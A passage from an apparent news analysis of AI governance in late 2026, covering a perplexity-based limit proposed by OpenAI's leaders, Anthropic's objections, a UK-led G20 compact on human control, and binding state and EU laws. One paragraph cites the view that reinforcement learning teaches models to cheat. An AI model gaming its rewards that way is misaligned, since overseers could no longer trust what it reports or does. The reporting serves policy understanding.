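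On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move as safety work improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal was progress from September, when Altman had been vague about what pacing would involve. OpenAI's leaders had not previously suggested a numerical limit that could require a company to stop.

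They suggested using perplexity as the number, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 on average, its perplexity is 10. If the probability improves to 1 in 5, the perplexity falls to 5. (The average is geometric, so words the model considered almost impossible raise its perplexity sharply.) Developers already measure perplexity during pretraining, and it tends to fall smoothly as they add computing power. Companies could therefore predict when they would reach a limit, which was impossible with the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4".

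Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, can make the model far better at writing software or breaking into networks while hardly changing its ability to predict ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more dangerous without breaking the agreement.

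Christiano's warning makes Kaplan's objection more serious, because a perplexity limit would encourage the kind of training that Christiano thinks teaches models to cheat. A badly chosen limit could therefore be worse than no limit, although companies could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do. They would still face Amodei's problem from September, that competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

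Brockman put his name to the proposal, which asked companies to accept limits, a few weeks after an election in which a group he had funded opposed state regulation. He could reply, without contradicting himself, that limits on superintelligence should be national or international and that fifty sets of state rules wouldn't help. But legislators will find that easier to believe if OpenAI supports one of the federal bills that would make such limits compulsory.

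### A compact named after Manchester

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

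The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it. Both signed similar language at Bletchley in 2023 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Disclosure of incidents would be new, and useful even without any limit on training, since an attack like July's could start in one country and do damage in another. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because governments that regard their best models as military assets will not want foreigners to inspect them.

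The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken whatever it produces. Trump's science adviser had said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Burnham may hope that a compact about human control, with no global regulator, would not count as governance. As his office describes it, the compact also has no cap on AI capabilities, so a country could sign it and keep racing to build more capable systems.

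A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles first. Britain has much less reason to wait than a small country where the main developers could simply stop selling, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The government's AI Security Institute can test a frontier model only if the developer lets it. Burnham would not need agreement from Washington or Beijing to propose a law giving the institute a right of access.

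### What is binding in early December

The United States has no federal law in force that was written for catastrophic AI risk. The accord and its deadlines, the June framework for showing models to officials, and the proposals by Altman, Brockman and Burnham are not binding. Federal officials can seriously harm a developer through export controls, the Pentagon's choice of suppliers, and the FTC's authority over deception, but Congress did not design these general powers to keep people in control of AI.

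The binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and Ziosi argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI policy well beyond California. Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with a law that Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the strongest American framework to date. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have kept passing AI laws despite the Trump administration's efforts to remove rules it considers burdensome.

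The European Union's AI Act remains the only one of these laws that lets an official order a frontier model off the market because of the systemic risk it poses. Such an order would apply only to the European market.

Bills that have not passed when a US Congress ends must start again in the next one. MONITOR, introduced on 3 December, will therefore lapse after a month if it has not passed, and Schiff would have to reintroduce it. The six companies' first deadline, for hiring an auditor, falls three days before the new Congress meets.
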